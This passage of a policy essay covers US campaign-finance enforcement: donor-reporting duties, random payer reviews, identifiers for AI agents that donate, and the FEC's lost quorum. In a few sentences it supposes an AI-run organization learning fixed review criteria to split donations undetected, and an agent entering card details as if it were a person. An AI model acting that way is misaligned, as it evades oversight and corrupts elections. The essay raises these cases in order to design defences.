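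The greater harm would be to those donors, who might never learn that a platform had reported their politics to the government. If regulators punished missed reports but not unnecessary ones, platforms would report almost anyone unusual, as banks have done. A narrower duty would cover only donors with a specific link, such as a shared payment card, and would require an employee to look for an innocent explanation before the platform files a report.

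Officials could also use fraud checks against their opponents. In the ActBlue dispute, for example, a judge found Texas's lawsuit retaliatory. Confidential reports about donors would give a government even more material to misuse.

The bill's sponsor, Representative Bryan Steil, argues that the law itself is weak, and that Congress wrote it before people donated online. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Introduces Sweeping Campaign Finance Reforms*, he says that someone can donate online under another person's name without getting caught. ActBlue replies that any standards should also apply to WinRed. It cites an Associated Press investigation that found Trump's campaign had listed citizenship as "verified" for only two of more than 200 donors living abroad.

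These positions are compatible, because rules that cover every platform would answer ActBlue's complaint about unequal standards, but officials could still enforce them selectively. Congress could reduce that risk by setting in advance what triggers a review, requiring a court order before investigators see donors' names, and publishing how many reports come from each platform. It could also give the reports to an agency designed, like the FEC, to need votes from both parties before it acts.

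### Reviews a splitter can't predict

A secret reporting threshold would be unfair to honest donors, who need to be able to find out when the law requires a report. But a regulator could keep its criteria for review confidential, as banks do, or choose some payers for review at random. An AI-run organization could learn fixed criteria by watching which payments attracted questions, but it couldn't predict random selections that way.

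It also works best against schemes with many payers. If a regulator reviews a share q of all payers at random, the chance that it picks at least one of a scheme's N payers is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If the regulator randomly reviewed one payer in 1,000, it would have a 99.3 percent chance of picking at least one payer from a scheme with 5,000 payers, but only a 9.5 percent chance with 100 payers. Random reviews would therefore add little where high thresholds let a small number of payers hide a large sum.

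To expose a scheme, a reviewer must also find out where the selected payer's money came from. Reviewing one in 1,000 of 4 million donors would mean questioning 4,000 people, nearly all innocent. After the *Bonta* decision, asking a randomly chosen person for bank records because of a $25 gift would be hard to justify. Companies would be better subjects for random review because they already keep accounts.

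### Identifying the person behind an AI agent

An AI agent's payment to a campaign could include an identifier traceable to the person or company responsible for the agent. A platform could then add together the payments from 40 accounts if the same person is responsible for all of them. The identifier could also clear innocent donors by showing that a different person is responsible for each of 40 companies using the same AI model.

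Payment companies would have to transmit the identifier, and AI providers or banks would have to verify the person behind it. People who let an assistant make small donations would lose some privacy, though the public wouldn't need to see their identifiers.

This would work only for agents that identify themselves. A controller who runs an openly available model on its own computers could have it enter card details as a person would, so platforms and banks would still need to verify the owner of each account. Congress could also make whoever authorizes an agent to spend money the legal donor of any political gift it makes. That would settle a question the FEC has not addressed, and it would help even without a technical identifier.

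### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs at least four members to exercise most of its powers. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, and since October 2025 it has had only two members, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, both Democrats. The commission's rules allow it to handle some routine business without a quorum, but only if members of both parties approve, so the two Democrats can't conduct that business either.

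President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee questioned them on November 17 and approved them along party lines on December 1, but the full Senate had not voted as of December 2 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Republicans hold 53 seats and probably have the votes to confirm them, but Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Ten Republican former commissioners have warned that delay could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

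Confirmation would restore the quorum, but enforcement would still not be easy. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* explains that decisions on enforcement, rules and advisory opinions need at least four votes. If the commission had exactly four members, any one of them could block a case.

They would also inherit a backlog that doubled in a year, from 154 to 307 pending cases. Nearly a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. Dozens will probably be dismissed, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Between October 2024 and December 2025, 52 employees left or were due to leave, about twice the usual rate.

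The remaining staff can still review and publish campaign reports, accept complaints and recommend whether the commission should pursue them, according to Broussard (2026), *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*. They can also continue investigations that commissioners approved earlier. But they can't start new investigations, refer cases to other enforcement agencies, write regulations or impose fines. Fines for fiscal year 2026 totaled zero when NOTUS checked for its article *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, compared with about $3.6 million in fiscal year 2022.

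Others can fill part of the gap:

- Federal prosecutors can charge willful straw donors without waiting for the FEC.
- States and cities can enforce their own rules in their own elections, as Arizona and New York City do. Federal law largely keeps them from regulating money in federal races.
- Platforms can refuse or refund suspicious gifts, but they can't demand bank records.
- A person who has filed a complaint can sue if the FEC fails to act on it within 120 days. If a court rules against the FEC and it still doesn't act, that person may be able to sue the alleged violator directly. This helps only if someone already suspects a scheme and can show that it harmed them.

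Some reforms depend more than others on the FEC. The SHIELD Act would apply only to gifts made more than 90 days after the FEC issued regulations, so it could not take effect while the FEC lacked the quorum to issue them. Confidential reports and random reviews would also achieve little while the FEC could not open new cases.

Prosecutors and courts could enforce a structuring offence, and platforms can tighten card checks without a new law. Congress could put the test for common control and a fixed starting date in the statute instead of leaving both to the FEC. The FEC doesn't handle lobbying disclosure, so a rule adding together subsidiaries' lobbying costs could take effect while the FEC's seats are empty.
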